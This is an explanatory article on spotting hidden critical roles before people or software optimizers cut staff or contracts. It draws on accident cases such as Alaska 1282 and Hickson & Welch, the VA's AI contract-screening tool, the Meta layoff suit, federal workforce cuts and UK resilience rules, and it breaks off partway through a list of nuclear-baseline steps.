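# Detecting hidden critical dependencies before an optimizer restructures an organization

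## What makes a role critical and why nobody notices

Organizations regularly eliminate positions, merge teams and end contracts to save money, and some now use software, including AI systems, to help choose what to cut. Any of these cuts can remove a role that looks idle or cheap but that something important depends on. Finding such roles beforehand draws on safety engineering, which studies how small failures combine into accidents, on the study of networks among people at work, and on the experience of chemical, nuclear and other hazardous industries, where some companies learned from fatal accidents to check a reorganization as they would check a change to machinery.

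### One mechanic on leave

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board, eight of whom had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an extra exit. In *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. In September 2023 staff at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to reach five faulty rivets beside it, and somebody later closed it without putting the bolts back.

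A door team of 24 people under one manager handled work on plugs. Plugs rarely had to be opened, and when they did, the job usually went to a team member with about 25 years' experience of 737 doors. He had learned how to do it from a technical document and had shown one colleague, possibly two. He was on leave on 18 and 19 September, the two days of the rivet work.

A supervisor had seen part of the problem on Sunday the 17th. She realized that nobody available could open a plug and decided that the job must wait until the door team came in during the week. On Monday the team came in without him. Boeing kept no record of which members had any experience with plugs, so she could not have checked who did. The manager asked a team leader to open the plug. The team leader had never opened one, and he answered that it would take special tools but he was not sure which. Someone opened it anyway,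 and the NTSB never established who.

Whoever opened the plug could evidently do that part of the job, but the rest was missed. The absent mechanic said that when he did this work, he also wrote a removal record, which lists the steps for restoring the parts and requires an inspector to check them. This time nobody wrote one. The inspector who signed off the rivet work on 20 September checked only that the listed steps had signatures, and by then wall panels covered the plug.

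His absence was at most one cause of the accident. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long, and 11 substantive revisions in ten years had not fixed the problem. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation*, the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, insisted that such an accident takes several system failures and is never caused by one individual alone. Nobody had cut the man's post, either. But for a task that came up a few times a year, a team of 24 depended on one member being at work that day, and the people planning the job had no list that showed this.

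### Posts, roles and dependencies

An *optimizer* is any system that recommends cuts or reorganizations to improve a measured goal such as cost. A spreadsheet that ranks departments by cost per customer counts, and so does a language model that reads job descriptions and proposes a smaller organization chart. When an optimizer removes a *post*, which is a position on the chart, the organization loses the *roles* that came with it. A role is a specific job or responsibility, and one post may include several. The Boeing mechanic held one post on the door crew, and his roles included routine door work, training and advising colleagues, opening plugs and writing up the removals.

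An important function has a *critical dependency* on a role if losing that role would do far more harm than its cost or visible output suggests. A *hidden dependency* is a critical dependency that does not appear in the records the decision-maker or optimizer uses. The mechanic's colleagues told the NTSB they knew he was the man to ask about doors, so the dependency was hidden only from people who relied on records. A *singleton* is a capability that only one person in the organization has.

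One of these terms can apply without the others. A factory may have a single licensed boiler engineer whose certificate is recorded in the personnel system. That engineer is a singleton and quite possibly critical, but not hidden. In another case, five people in one office may all know the workaround that keeps payroll running, while no document mentions it. None of them is a singleton, but if a plan closes the office, the organization still loses the workaround.

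A role's criticality does not measure its holder's worth. Someone can be talented, influential and trusted by clients without holding a role whose loss would stop anything. If Boeing had trained two more people to open plugs, it would no longer have depended on the mechanic, but he would have been just as expert. Seniority is no better guide. The door manager supervised the whole team but had no experience of opening a plug. Hard work is probably the most misleading sign, because records capture activity best, and the busiest member of a team may spend every shift on jobs that a dozen colleagues could do.

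### Why the dependency stays out of sight

Critical work can go unnoticed simply because it is rare. Between the start of 2022 and the arrival of the accident aircraft, the Renton factory recorded plug openings on six aircraft, roughly one in a hundred, at a time when it was building at least 30 a month. If the openings fell at random over those twenty months, a three-month sample of the door team's work had about a 40% chance of containing none. Emergency roles are used even less often. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns employers in its 2003 guidance, *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, not to staff for normal operation only.

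Other roles are busy all year, but their results are hard to see because their job is to prevent problems. When a corrosion inspector does good work, outsiders see only that nothing corroded. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why experience often fails to teach people the value of such work. When people move time from maintenance and improvement into production, output rises at once, while the capability that the neglected work sustained declines gradually and later.

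In their hypothetical example, managers press for six more productive hours per worker each week. The workers gain two by cutting back on breaks and other idle time, and four by dropping training and improvement work. The managers attribute all six to harder work, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure threefold. When performance declines months later, nobody connects it to the dropped training and improvement work.

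Much work also never enters a record. *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that no work is inherently visible. People always see it through selected indicators, such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and different indicators reveal different work. According to HSE, most hazardous sites have important skills, relationships and activities that nobody has written down, and a reorganization can lose them unless someone makes a specific effort to capture them by talking to the people involved. Boeing's on-the-job training for the door team had no task list, grading or documentation, so people could tell only informally who had learned what.

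A backup hides a dependency by making the loss of either person look harmless. Suppose two people can restart a pump, and each is independently absent one working day in ten. Both are absent one day in a hundred. If the organization cuts one post, nobody is there to restart the pump one day in ten, but on the other nine days everything runs as before and the cut seems to have done no harm.

Something like this happened at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, where an explosion in 1998 killed two people and injured eight. Human Factors 101's *Organisational change*, written by a former HSE inspector, describes how Esso moved its experienced engineers from the plant to Melbourne in 1992, reduced the number of supervisors and their time on the plant after a restructuring in 1993, and left managers' posts vacant. Before these changes, an operator facing an unfamiliar fault had several people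 to ask. The official inquiry found it hard to evaluate the link between the accident and Esso's failure to assess the changes.

An organization can also lose its backups without anyone deciding to cut them. A Boeing executive estimated that the share of the 737 programme's employees with more than ten years' experience fell from close to half to 25 or 30% over a decade. *Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017) recounts how a restructuring at a uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, put more work and night shifts on one crew, which then lost its most experienced member to a health problem. In September 1999 the crew bypassed the approved procedure and set off an uncontrolled nuclear reaction.

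### Hickson & Welch

Hickson & Welch, a chemical manufacturer in Castleford, Yorkshire, abolished the post of plant manager in a reorganization in August 1991. Each plant manager had run a small production team, and the company made senior operatives into team leaders instead. HSE's *The fire at Hickson & Welch Ltd* (1994) reports that in the area that made nitrotoluenes, a family of unstable compounds, one area manager was responsible for more than 70 people and for maintenance that another department had previously handled. The team leaders there started their new duties on 7 September 1992.

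Two weeks later the area manager ordered staff to clean a distillation vessel that nobody had opened for cleaning in 30 years. They heated the sludge with steam, relying on a thermometer that sat above the sludge and measured only the air temperature. Nobody analysed a sample. The sludge began to heat itself, and a jet of flame shot out of the vessel and into the nearby offices. Five people died. The team leader who issued the day's permits had not worked on that plant in the ten years before his appointment.

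HSE concluded that a thorough hazard assessment of the cleaning job could have prevented the accident. Among its wider lessons was that companies should assess the workload a restructuring creates, so that key people have the time and cover to do their jobs. HSE did not claim that a plant manager would have stopped the work, and the area manager's mistake is evidence against that idea. He had been at the factory for over 30 years and had once been plant manager on the same plant, yet he took the sludge for a harmless tar. The reorganization had kept his expertise on the site, but it had removed a layer of management between him and the vessel and left him much less time. Several area managers had already raised their workload with senior management.

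### What an optimizer adds

People made all these mistakes unaided. An optimizer is liable to make them worse, even if the software works exactly as intended.

Payroll records give the exact salary for a role. The expected harm from losing the role is a probability multiplied by a loss, and for a rare or unrecorded dependency the database contains neither number. Leaving the harm out of the calculation is the same as counting it as zero, so any saving, however small, justifies the cut. Later data may then appear to confirm the recommendation, because savings show up in the next month's accounts and harm can take much longer to appear. HSE advises employers to plan reviews for as long as six months to a year after a reorganization because the effects can be that slow to emerge. If designers tune an optimizer on the first quarter's results, it will learn to treat cuts as harmless.

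Nobody can measure the value of a role directly, so an optimizer has to rely on what the organization records, such as tickets closed, messages sent, and hours billed. The choice of indicators determines which work counts. A manager who knows what a worker contributes beyond these records can correct for the omission, but a formula cannot unless someone supplies that information.

Spare capacity is especially easy to undervalue. In a cost model, the second person who can do a job and the engineer who waits for an alarm both appear underused, although the organization is paying for them to be available.

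An optimizer can also propose hundreds of changes in one plan, and the plan may be dangerous even if each change is safe on its own. If Ann's post can be cut because Bill can cover for her, and Bill's because Ann can cover for him, a method that scores posts one at a time will approve both cuts. A plan with fifty cuts has 1,225 pairs to check, plus groups of three or more. HSE's website, in advice meant for human planners, cautions against making too many changes at once because some may not get enough attention. An optimizer with good data on who can do what could check the pairs faster than any committee, but such data seldom exist.

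### The opposite error

Almost anyone can argue that their own job is essential, and HSE concedes that serious warnings about a reorganization arrive mixed with natural concerns and complaints. An organization that protected every role called essential could never drop obsolete work, move people to understaffed areas, or fix a bad structure. HSE regards change as a normal part of business and often as an opportunity to improve safety.

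Freezing the posts would not even protect the functions, because the person in a post can be away. Boeing still employed its mechanic, but he was on leave. HSE says the effort of assessment should be proportionate to the hazard and to the scale and complexity of the change, and Human Factors 101 adds that it need not be overly bureaucratic. A usable method therefore has to clear most roles quickly and still catch the few that are critical.

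People use three kinds of method to find critical roles. In failure analysis, they start from an event that the organization must avoid and reason backward, with fault trees and similar tools, to the roles that prevent it. In record and network analysis, they use records of work, such as messages, documents and code, to measure each person's position and find those on whom an unusual amount depends. In absence testing, they look at what stopped working when somebody was away, or arrange an absence and watch what happens.

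## What automated tools for cutting staff and contracts have measured

The best-documented recent cuts made little use of any of these methods. The people planning them mostly relied on existing records, such as the opening pages of a contract or an employee's performance ratings. In 2025, a language model picked out contracts for possible cancellation at one US government department, and 26 Meta employees allege that AI systems selected them for dismissal. The US government also has a program that ranks employees for layoffs by fixed rules, without AI. There is no evidence that AI chose who lost their jobs in other large cuts, including one at the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Several companies have also replaced workers with AI and later hired people again, but the AI in those cases did not necessarily choose which jobs to cut.

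### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, had 76,000 contracts by its own count. On 17 March Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started work there for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. In June the news organization ProPublica reported that Lavingia had finished the first version of a contract-screening tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

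The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI language model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, then to assess whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. Current models could process every contract in full, but a contract seldom lists everything that would stop without it.

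Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag services that VA employees could easily perform. In a companion article on the prompts, ProPublica found that he had not defined terms such as "core medical/benefits" and had given the model little information about how the VA works. The model mentioned "direct patient care", in one wording or another, in almost all of its justifications, and in a third of them it argued that VA staff might be able to do the work themselves.

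The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. Its stated reason for one was that the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That is true, but it has little bearing on whether the VA can do without the service. Suppose a nurse needs a patient's record, the record system needs a network, and the network needs a maintenance contract. If the contract ends, the nurse will eventually be unable to get the record, unless somebody has a substitute for one of the steps. A rule that counts steps from patient care will tend to flag support services, however much depends on them. In a single sentence, the model described one service as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" and flagged it as administrative support. It also flagged a core part of the VA's purchasing system.

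The tool did worse when it lacked information about a contract. For one contract, the model returned "not found" in every field but still flagged the contract, citing a lack of evidence of essential medical procedures or clinical support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients. The tool treated missing information as a reason to cut, much as a cost model treats an unrecorded harm as zero. Lavingia could have had the tool set such contracts aside for a person to read.

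The model also hallucinated contract values. It listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, when some were worth as little as $35,000. A simple check for repeated figures would have exposed the mistake, and the correct values were in a public database. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

ProPublica noticed that the clarifications Lavingia added to the prompt after earlier mistakes all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. He thought one set probably followed a DOGE colleague's complaint that the tool was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have complained that it was too aggressive, or at least the prompt shows no sign of it.

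Lavingia defended the human review of the tool's list, not the tool's accuracy. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and he said the department terminated nothing without human review. The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

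Human review works only if the reviewers know more than the tool and have time to use what they know. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff had received lists of contracts that DOGE wanted to end. An internal email limited each justification for keeping a contract to 255 characters, and one employee remembered having just a few hours to respond. That limit predates the AI tool and may not have applied to its list. An adequate justification could sometimes fit, since the two sentences in the ceiling-lift contract on why the lifts matter total 190 characters. But 255 characters leaves little room to explain what would fail first, what that would stop, and why nobody else could step in.

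The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in developing cancer treatments. This does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations, and ProPublica did not trace any failure in patient care to them. The VA said it would not cancel contracts for work it could not do itself unless it had a contingency plan.

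Even so, the model flagged more than 500 contracts because employees could supposedly do the work. At the time, the VA had a hiring freeze and aimed to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 staff. Cutting both the contracts and the employees could leave no one to do the work, which is the same mistake as cutting both Ann and Bill.

### The allegations against Meta

Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of the employees selected sued anonymously in a federal court in California. According to ABC7 Chicago's *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (2026), they allege that Meta chose whom to lay off using internal AI systems, keystroke and activity monitoring, dashboards showing how much each employee used AI, and performance rankings produced partly by an algorithm. Employees on medical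 or parental leave cannot build up such scores, and the plaintiffs say Meta made no allowance for that.

*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports more of the alleged inputs, including browser history, messages and "second brain" agents that the company had trained on employees' own documents. The plaintiffs' complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), alleges that the layoff list did not come from "managers who knew the work".

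Meta says the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. One of its human resources directors, Linh Doan, said in a written court declaration that business leaders had used documented criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, function, specialized skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure.

No court has settled which account is right. In July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs, although he found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits". The two sides' declarations conflicted sharply, and discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, had not yet taken place. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 24 August Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to win a preliminary injunction. The record so far had not persuaded him that they would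 probably succeed, and he thought the claims likely belonged in private arbitration. In arbitration, the plaintiffs could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs.

The suit is about discrimination, so even a complete victory would not show that Meta lost anyone it needed. If Meta used the measures the plaintiffs describe, those measures would be a poor guide to dependence. Keystrokes show how much somebody typed. An employee's three-month absence gives an employer a rare chance to see which work stops, but an activity score would show only that the employee typed nothing. Among the criteria Meta says it used, specialized skills come closest to measuring dependence, though a rare skill isn't necessarily critical.

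### What AutoRIF ranks

The Pentagon created the layoff program AutoRIF decades ago, but agencies had rarely used it in recent years. RIF stands for "reduction in force", the US government's term for a layoff. Human resources staff usually work through spreadsheets of seniority, veteran status and performance by hand instead, according to The Independent's *DOGE plans to roll out new software to speed up job cuts*. In 2025, under DOGE's direction, developers at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, turned AutoRIF into a web application. It was also renamed the Workforce Reshaping Tool, according to Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government to Use Software for Rapid Layoffs* (2025).

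OPM's Workforce Reshaping Tool applies a fixed set of rules copied from federal regulations and produces a retention register, a list of employees in the order in which the agency must keep them. Some people were alarmed that an algorithm would be firing civil servants, and Kunkler (2025) wrote in March, in *Seems a bit DOGE-y*, that it was unclear whether the new version of the tool involved AI. OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Workforce Reshaping Tool (WRT)* (2025), dated the end of April, states that it does not.

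The agency decides which posts to abolish, and the tool works out which employees lose their jobs as a result. The agency uploads 32 items about each employee, including job title, grade, salary, security clearance, length of service and performance ratings. The items include the number of the employee's position description but not the description itself, and they don't cover which tasks only this employee can do or who relies on them.

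Employees compete only against others in interchangeable posts. The agency decides which posts are interchangeable based on official descriptions of the duties, not on what each employee can do. An agency with a team like Boeing's door crew might well have put the only man who knew how to open a door plug on the same register as colleagues who had never worked on one.

The rules for ranking employees in a reduction in force changed on 2 September 2026. *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026), a memorandum from OPM's director, explains that performance now comes first. Each of an employee's last three ratings earns 7 points for outstanding, 5 for exceeding "fully successful", 3 for fully successful and none for anything lower. Veterans and others with veterans' preference receive 3 extra points, or 5 for a sufficiently serious service-connected disability. Type of tenure and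 then length of service break ties.

OPM's worked example has four employees. Rivera, with two outstanding ratings and one at the next level, has 7 + 7 + 5 = 19 points and ranks first. Taylor has 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 points for performance and 5 for a disability, for a total of 18. The other two also have 18 points, but Taylor has the weaker form of tenure, so ranks last. If the agency abolishes one of the four posts, Taylor is the first to go. The points and ranking would be the same even if Taylor were the only one of the four who could restore the payroll system after a crash.

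The regulations do give the agency a way to keep Taylor. It may retain a lower-ranked employee whose duties nobody else could take over within 90 days without "undue interruption", and a related exception lets it postpone a departure for the same reason. This is a sensible test of dependence because it is based on how long a replacement would take. But the exception is optional, and an agency can use it only if somebody knows about the duties and speaks up, so it can protect a singleton whom managers already recognize but usually won't protect against a hidden dependency. Also, when an agency abolishes every post in a unit within 180 days, it draws up no register, so there is no ranking to make an exception to.

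Employees who receive a layoff notice can inspect the register, and they can appeal on the ground that the agency broke the rules. But an agency can follow every rule and still dismiss the only person who can restore the payroll.

### Cuts with no AI known to have made the choice

AutoRIF cannot account for most of the shrinkage in the federal workforce. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 22 major agencies lost nearly 256,000 employees between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 11% of the total. Agencies laid people off, but they also restricted hiring and paid people to resign. About 65% of the year's departures came in the second half, as employees who had accepted deferred resignation left.

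One of the smaller cuts attracted the most attention: on Thursday 13 February 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, dismissed a group of probationary employees. No AI is known to have chosen them, and accounts of their number differ. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, the National Nuclear Security Administration (2025) reported that it had rescinded 150 of 177 termination notices, leaving 27 dismissals in place. Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers* (2025), an Associated Press story, cites three unnamed officials who put the dismissals at up to 350, and reports that the agency's acting head had reversed all but 28 by late Friday night. The Energy Department said that fewer than 50 people had lost their jobs and that most did administrative and clerical work. That figure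 would be consistent with the dismissals left after the reversal, but not with the 177 notices in the agency's letter.

The agency had started from a list of about 300 employees on probation. Employees on probation are normally new, but this list also included people with long government careers who had recently been promoted to supervisory or senior executive posts. Probationary status therefore did not reliably indicate how much someone knew about the work.

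The NNSA told Markey that it had evaluated each post for "immediate impacts to national security and public safety". If so, it reversed that assessment for 85% of the notices, in about a day according to the Associated Press. It gave Markey no reason for the reversal. It may have discovered that it needed the people or responded to the public outcry, so the reversal does not prove that there were 150 critical dependencies.

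Of the 27 people who stayed dismissed, ten were program analysts and two were general engineers, one of them at the field office for Pantex, the Texas plant where workers reassemble warheads. The agency may have been able to spare them all, but it had tested for immediate effects. Losing a budget analyst or an engineer on a long project could have no immediate effect and still cause serious problems a year later.

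Withdrawing a notice did not always bring the person back. The agency could not reach everyone it wanted to reinstate, and some were unsure whether to return. Meanwhile, 153 employees had asked to take deferred resignation. The NNSA had exempted 503 posts from that offer, including the federal agents who transport nuclear materials, but it told Markey that it could not refuse an individual's request without exempting a whole category of posts. That rule protects recognizable specialists but not a singleton in a post with an ordinary title.

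The Defense Department made a far larger cut. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that the department's civilian workforce fell by 78,375 during 2025, from 793,155 to 714,780, or about 10%. Of those who left, 46,229 took deferred resignation. The department also hired about 59,500 fewer people than in an average year, and terminated only about 1,570 employees on probation, slightly fewer than usual. So the posts that emptied were largely those whose holders wanted to leave, or had left before the department could replace them. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *Public Comment Reduction in Force* that nearly all the government's tools for cutting staff have some adverse selection effect, so using them often weakens the government's ability to do its work.

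By law, the department must analyse the effects on workload, readiness and five other matters before it reduces its budgeted civilian workforce. Officials told GAO that this requirement applied to deferred resignations but not to the hiring freeze or the dismissal of probationary employees. Most of the 12 parts of the department that GAO examined closely had done some analysis, but it often had gaps. The National Guard had not done the required analysis for the second round of deferred resignations because it had not asked to exempt any employees.

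The Defense Contract Audit Agency won an exemption for its auditors in the first round but did not ask for another. The Secretary of Defense had said that exemptions should be rare, and auditors made up too much of the agency's staff for their exemption to meet that standard. His instruction was meant to prevent special pleading, but it discouraged the agency from protecting its central function.

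Some of the data was also wrong. Employees applied for the first round by replying "Resign" to an email, and officials told GAO that questions and out-of-office messages may have been recorded as resignations. About 550 Army employees said their applications were errors. Navy guidance then required the service to eliminate one post for every applicant, including those it kept because it judged that it could not spare them.

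US Space Command came closer to a proper check by filling in a template for each of 23 posts it wanted to exempt. The template covered the post's role in the mission, the holder's unique skills and institutional knowledge, and the added risk if that person left. Such a form takes time, and officials in eight of the 12 organizations complained that the analysis for the second round was difficult, often because deadlines were so short. For the dismissals of probationary staff, headquarters at one point allowed two days to identify everyone who was not critical.

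Officials in eight of the 12 organizations reported measurable benefits, and officials in nine reported problems such as strained capacity. None of this establishes that the cuts broke anything important. GAO criticized the department for not consistently analysing the effects beforehand and for having no plan to learn from them afterwards. The department agreed to GAO's recommendation to make such a plan, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Congress has extended the legal requirement to reductions of 50 or more employees made outside the normal budget process.

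### Jobs that companies gave to AI and then refilled

In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that it had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports both cases as examples of what some now call the "AI boomerang". In the article, Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says companies often overlook the work people do beyond their job descriptions. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, says they spend too little time finding out where people add value.

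That explanation is plausible, but these two cases do not test it. Ford's figure of 350 engineers includes both hires and promotions, so it is not a count of dismissed engineers who came back. Ford also still credits AI with an important part of its gains in quality. Klarna always knew that its customers needed somebody to answer them, so that dependency was not hidden. Its serious mistake seems to have been misjudging the chatbot.

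Evidence about how often employers rehire after AI-related cuts comes largely from companies with a commercial interest in hiring. Hiring managers in finance, marketing, legal work and health care told Robert Half, a staffing firm, that they had hired people for the same or similar work after such cuts. They said the roles needed human oversight and skills such as quality control. An executive at SHL, which makes employment tests, said companies were now rehiring "in real time".

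A vendor's survey can still show that some managers refilled jobs, and it can record their reasons while they remember them. To estimate how common reversals are, a researcher would need to know how the vendor chose its respondents, what it asked them, and how many cuts never led to a rehire. Asking only managers who had rehired would miss companies that cut the same jobs and never needed them back, as well as companies that have not yet noticed a loss. The SHL executive said that companies do not always publicize their reversals, so news reports probably undercount them. Bussewitz concludes that it is hard to know how often reversals happen.

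A company may rehire the same person for the same job for several reasons. Demand may have risen, the replacement software may have failed at work that everyone knew was important, or the company may have kept the right skills but too few people. To show that the cut had broken a hidden dependency, the company would have to identify an important function that suffered, trace the damage to the missing role, and check that the records behind the decision contained no sign of the connection.

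## Listing what must not fail and who prevents it

Before a company cuts anything, it can list its important functions and the people they depend on, then check the restructuring plan against that list. In Britain, nuclear site operators keep such a list as a condition of their licence, and banks and insurers must map the people and equipment their most important services depend on. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises other hazardous businesses to trace each affected person's tasks from the old organization to the new one whenever they reorganize.

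### A water company with six employees

Suppose a small water company has a manager, two operators, a laboratory analyst, a control engineer and a clerk. It also has a contract with an outside repair firm. Its treatment works adds chlorine to the water automatically. On average, once every two years, a dosing fault lets water through with too little chlorine. Harm follows if nobody detects the fault in time, or if somebody detects it but nobody repairs it in time.

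An optimizer analyses a year of tickets, log entries and messages and proposes cutting the clerk and the engineer, who show the least recorded activity. The records are accurate, since the engineer's equipment seldom breaks and the clerk processes only a few invoices a day. But if dosing faults occur at random, there is about a 61% chance that none occurred that year, in which case the records cannot show how anyone responds to one.

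| Person | Everyday work | Part in a dosing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Runs the company and deals with regulators | Decides whether to warn customers |
| Two operators | Run the works, with one always on call | Respond to the low-chlorine alarm |
| Laboratory analyst | Tests water samples twice a day | Finds low chlorine if the alarm fails |
| Control engineer | Maintains the automatic controls | Repairs the dosing equipment |
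| Clerk | Handles invoices, supplies and contracts | Calls out the repair contractor |
| Repair contractor | None at the works | Repairs the dosing equipment if the engineer is away |

The engineer is the only employee who can do the repair. The contractor will not send anyone without an order number, and only the clerk knows how to issue one. None of this is in the data the optimizer used, so the company has to learn this some other way.

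### Which failures count

If the company listed everything it does, almost every post would support something on the list. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, wants a relatively short list. Its *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021) requires each firm to identify its "important business services". These are services the firm provides to outsiders that, if disrupted, could threaten the firm's own soundness, the protection of an insurer's policyholders or, for some firms, the stability of the financial system.

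The policy took effect on 31 March 2022 and is still in force. The PRA (2026) still refers firms to SS1/21 on how to identify a service's users, in incident-reporting guidance that takes effect in March 2027.

A second regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), applies a different test to many of the same firms. According to its *Operational resilience* (2026), a service is also important if its disruption could cause intolerable harm to even one client. The water company would do better to start from this test, because unsafe water can make a customer ill long before it threatens the company's finances. Supplying safe water clearly passes the test, but answering questions about bills does not, since a week's delay would annoy people without injuring them.

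Internal services such as payroll and human resources cannot be on a bank's list in their own right. The bank accounts for them later, if an important service turns out to need them. In the PRA's example, a bank cannot execute a trade until its risk management department clears it. The clearance process is therefore part of the service, and the bank has to make it resilient, but it can leave the rest of the department off the map. Similarly, the water company's invoicing is not a vital public service, but a repair depends on one small part of the clerk's job, issuing an order number.

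A list that starts from services to customers can miss dangers to staff. It would probably have left out the cleaning job at Hickson & Welch. A water company that stores chlorine would need a separate entry for leaks that could injure its own staff.

### How much disruption is tolerable

For each important service, a bank or insurer must also set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption it can accept. The tolerance always includes a length of time, and a firm may add other measures, such as the number of transactions affected. To find the limit, the firm can imagine the service stopping for a certain period, judge the harm, and consider longer periods until the harm would be intolerable.

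The PRA tells firms to assume the disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability when they set the limit. If a firm considers probability at this stage, a manager can keep a function off the list by arguing that it has never failed. Probability still matters a great deal in deciding how much to spend on prevention.

The time limit must also hold at peak demand. Suppose underdosed water normally takes two days to pass through the water company's storage reservoir and reach customers. On the hottest days people use water twice as fast, so it takes only one day. The company should therefore allow at most 24 hours from the start of the fault for both detection and repair. A contractor who can come within three days may be adequate for less urgent work, such as mending a fence, but can't cover for the engineer during a dosing fault.

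Services can also fail together. The PRA expects firms to consider this when services share resources or when losing them at the same time would worsen the harm to customers. A storm might flood the water company's pumps, cut its power and disrupt the dosing while the same two operators are on duty. The company can rehearse this in a scenario exercise, but it needs to know who is supposed to do what before it can plan the exercise.

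After setting its tolerances, a firm maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service requires, including those from outside suppliers. It must update the map at least once a year. The PRA lets the firm choose the level of detail, as long as the map can reveal weaknesses. This is sensible, but it makes it easy to stop too soon. A map that lists only "the maintenance function" as a dependency of dosing repairs is correct, but it does not show that the function consists of one engineer and a contractor arrangement that only the clerk can use.

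Firms had until 31 March 2025 to complete enough mapping and testing to stay within their tolerances. A year later the FCA reported good progress, but it recognized that many firms would still struggle to stay within them after a severe cyberattack or a major failure at a supplier. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026) that the FCA also wants firms to be able to identify when a disruption would start to harm consumers. Evidently some large financial firms still find it hard to say how long a disruption can last before it does.

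### Following each task into the new organization

HSE's method starts from a proposed change. Planners identify everyone the change will affect, in both the existing and proposed organizations, then list each person's tasks, the skills those tasks require and the time they take. HSE calls this work painstaking. The list must include communication, paperwork and duties outside a person's normal work, such as emergency roles.

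The planners then compare the two organizations, looking for tasks that nobody will do any longer, people who will need training, and people who will have too much work. At the water company, repairing the dosing equipment and issuing the contractor's order number would immediately lack an owner.

The company could give the second task to the manager, who could learn it in minutes, but HSE also tells planners to check whether one person may have to do several things at the same time. During a dosing fault, the manager would already be deciding whether to warn customers and talking to regulators. The company might still judge that the manager could make one more phone call, or it might prefer to teach both operators how to issue the order. Either solution would take little effort, but the company would have had no reason to consider it if nobody had written the task down.

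Even a change as small as merging two roles deserves a check, because a task can get lost without any post disappearing. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020), written for both small and large businesses, gives such a merger as an example of organizational change.

This kind of mapping is good at finding tasks that planners forgot to reassign, but weaker at finding people they wrongly think the plan won't affect, because they never list those people. Each map also covers only one change and soon goes out of date. HSE therefore suggests that larger organizations keep a permanent register of people and their safety-related tasks, so they don't have to start again each time. The law requires nuclear sites to keep a register.

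### Who belongs on a nuclear baseline

The nuclear version of the register is the *nuclear baseline*, a record of the structure, staffing and skills that a site needs to remain safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors in *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) that the baseline is meant to demonstrate that the organization is adequate and to give the company a reference point for judging any proposed change.

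The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's guide, *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), sets out nine steps. First, a company appoints qualified people to manage the baseline and makes line managers accountable for its accuracy. Second, it defines the activities that affect nuclear safety, before considering any post. Starting with the organization chart would mean asking what each existing post is for, and most people can find a purpose for most posts. Third, the company decides which capabilities it must keep under its own control and which it can buy from outside. Fourth, it records its organization chart.

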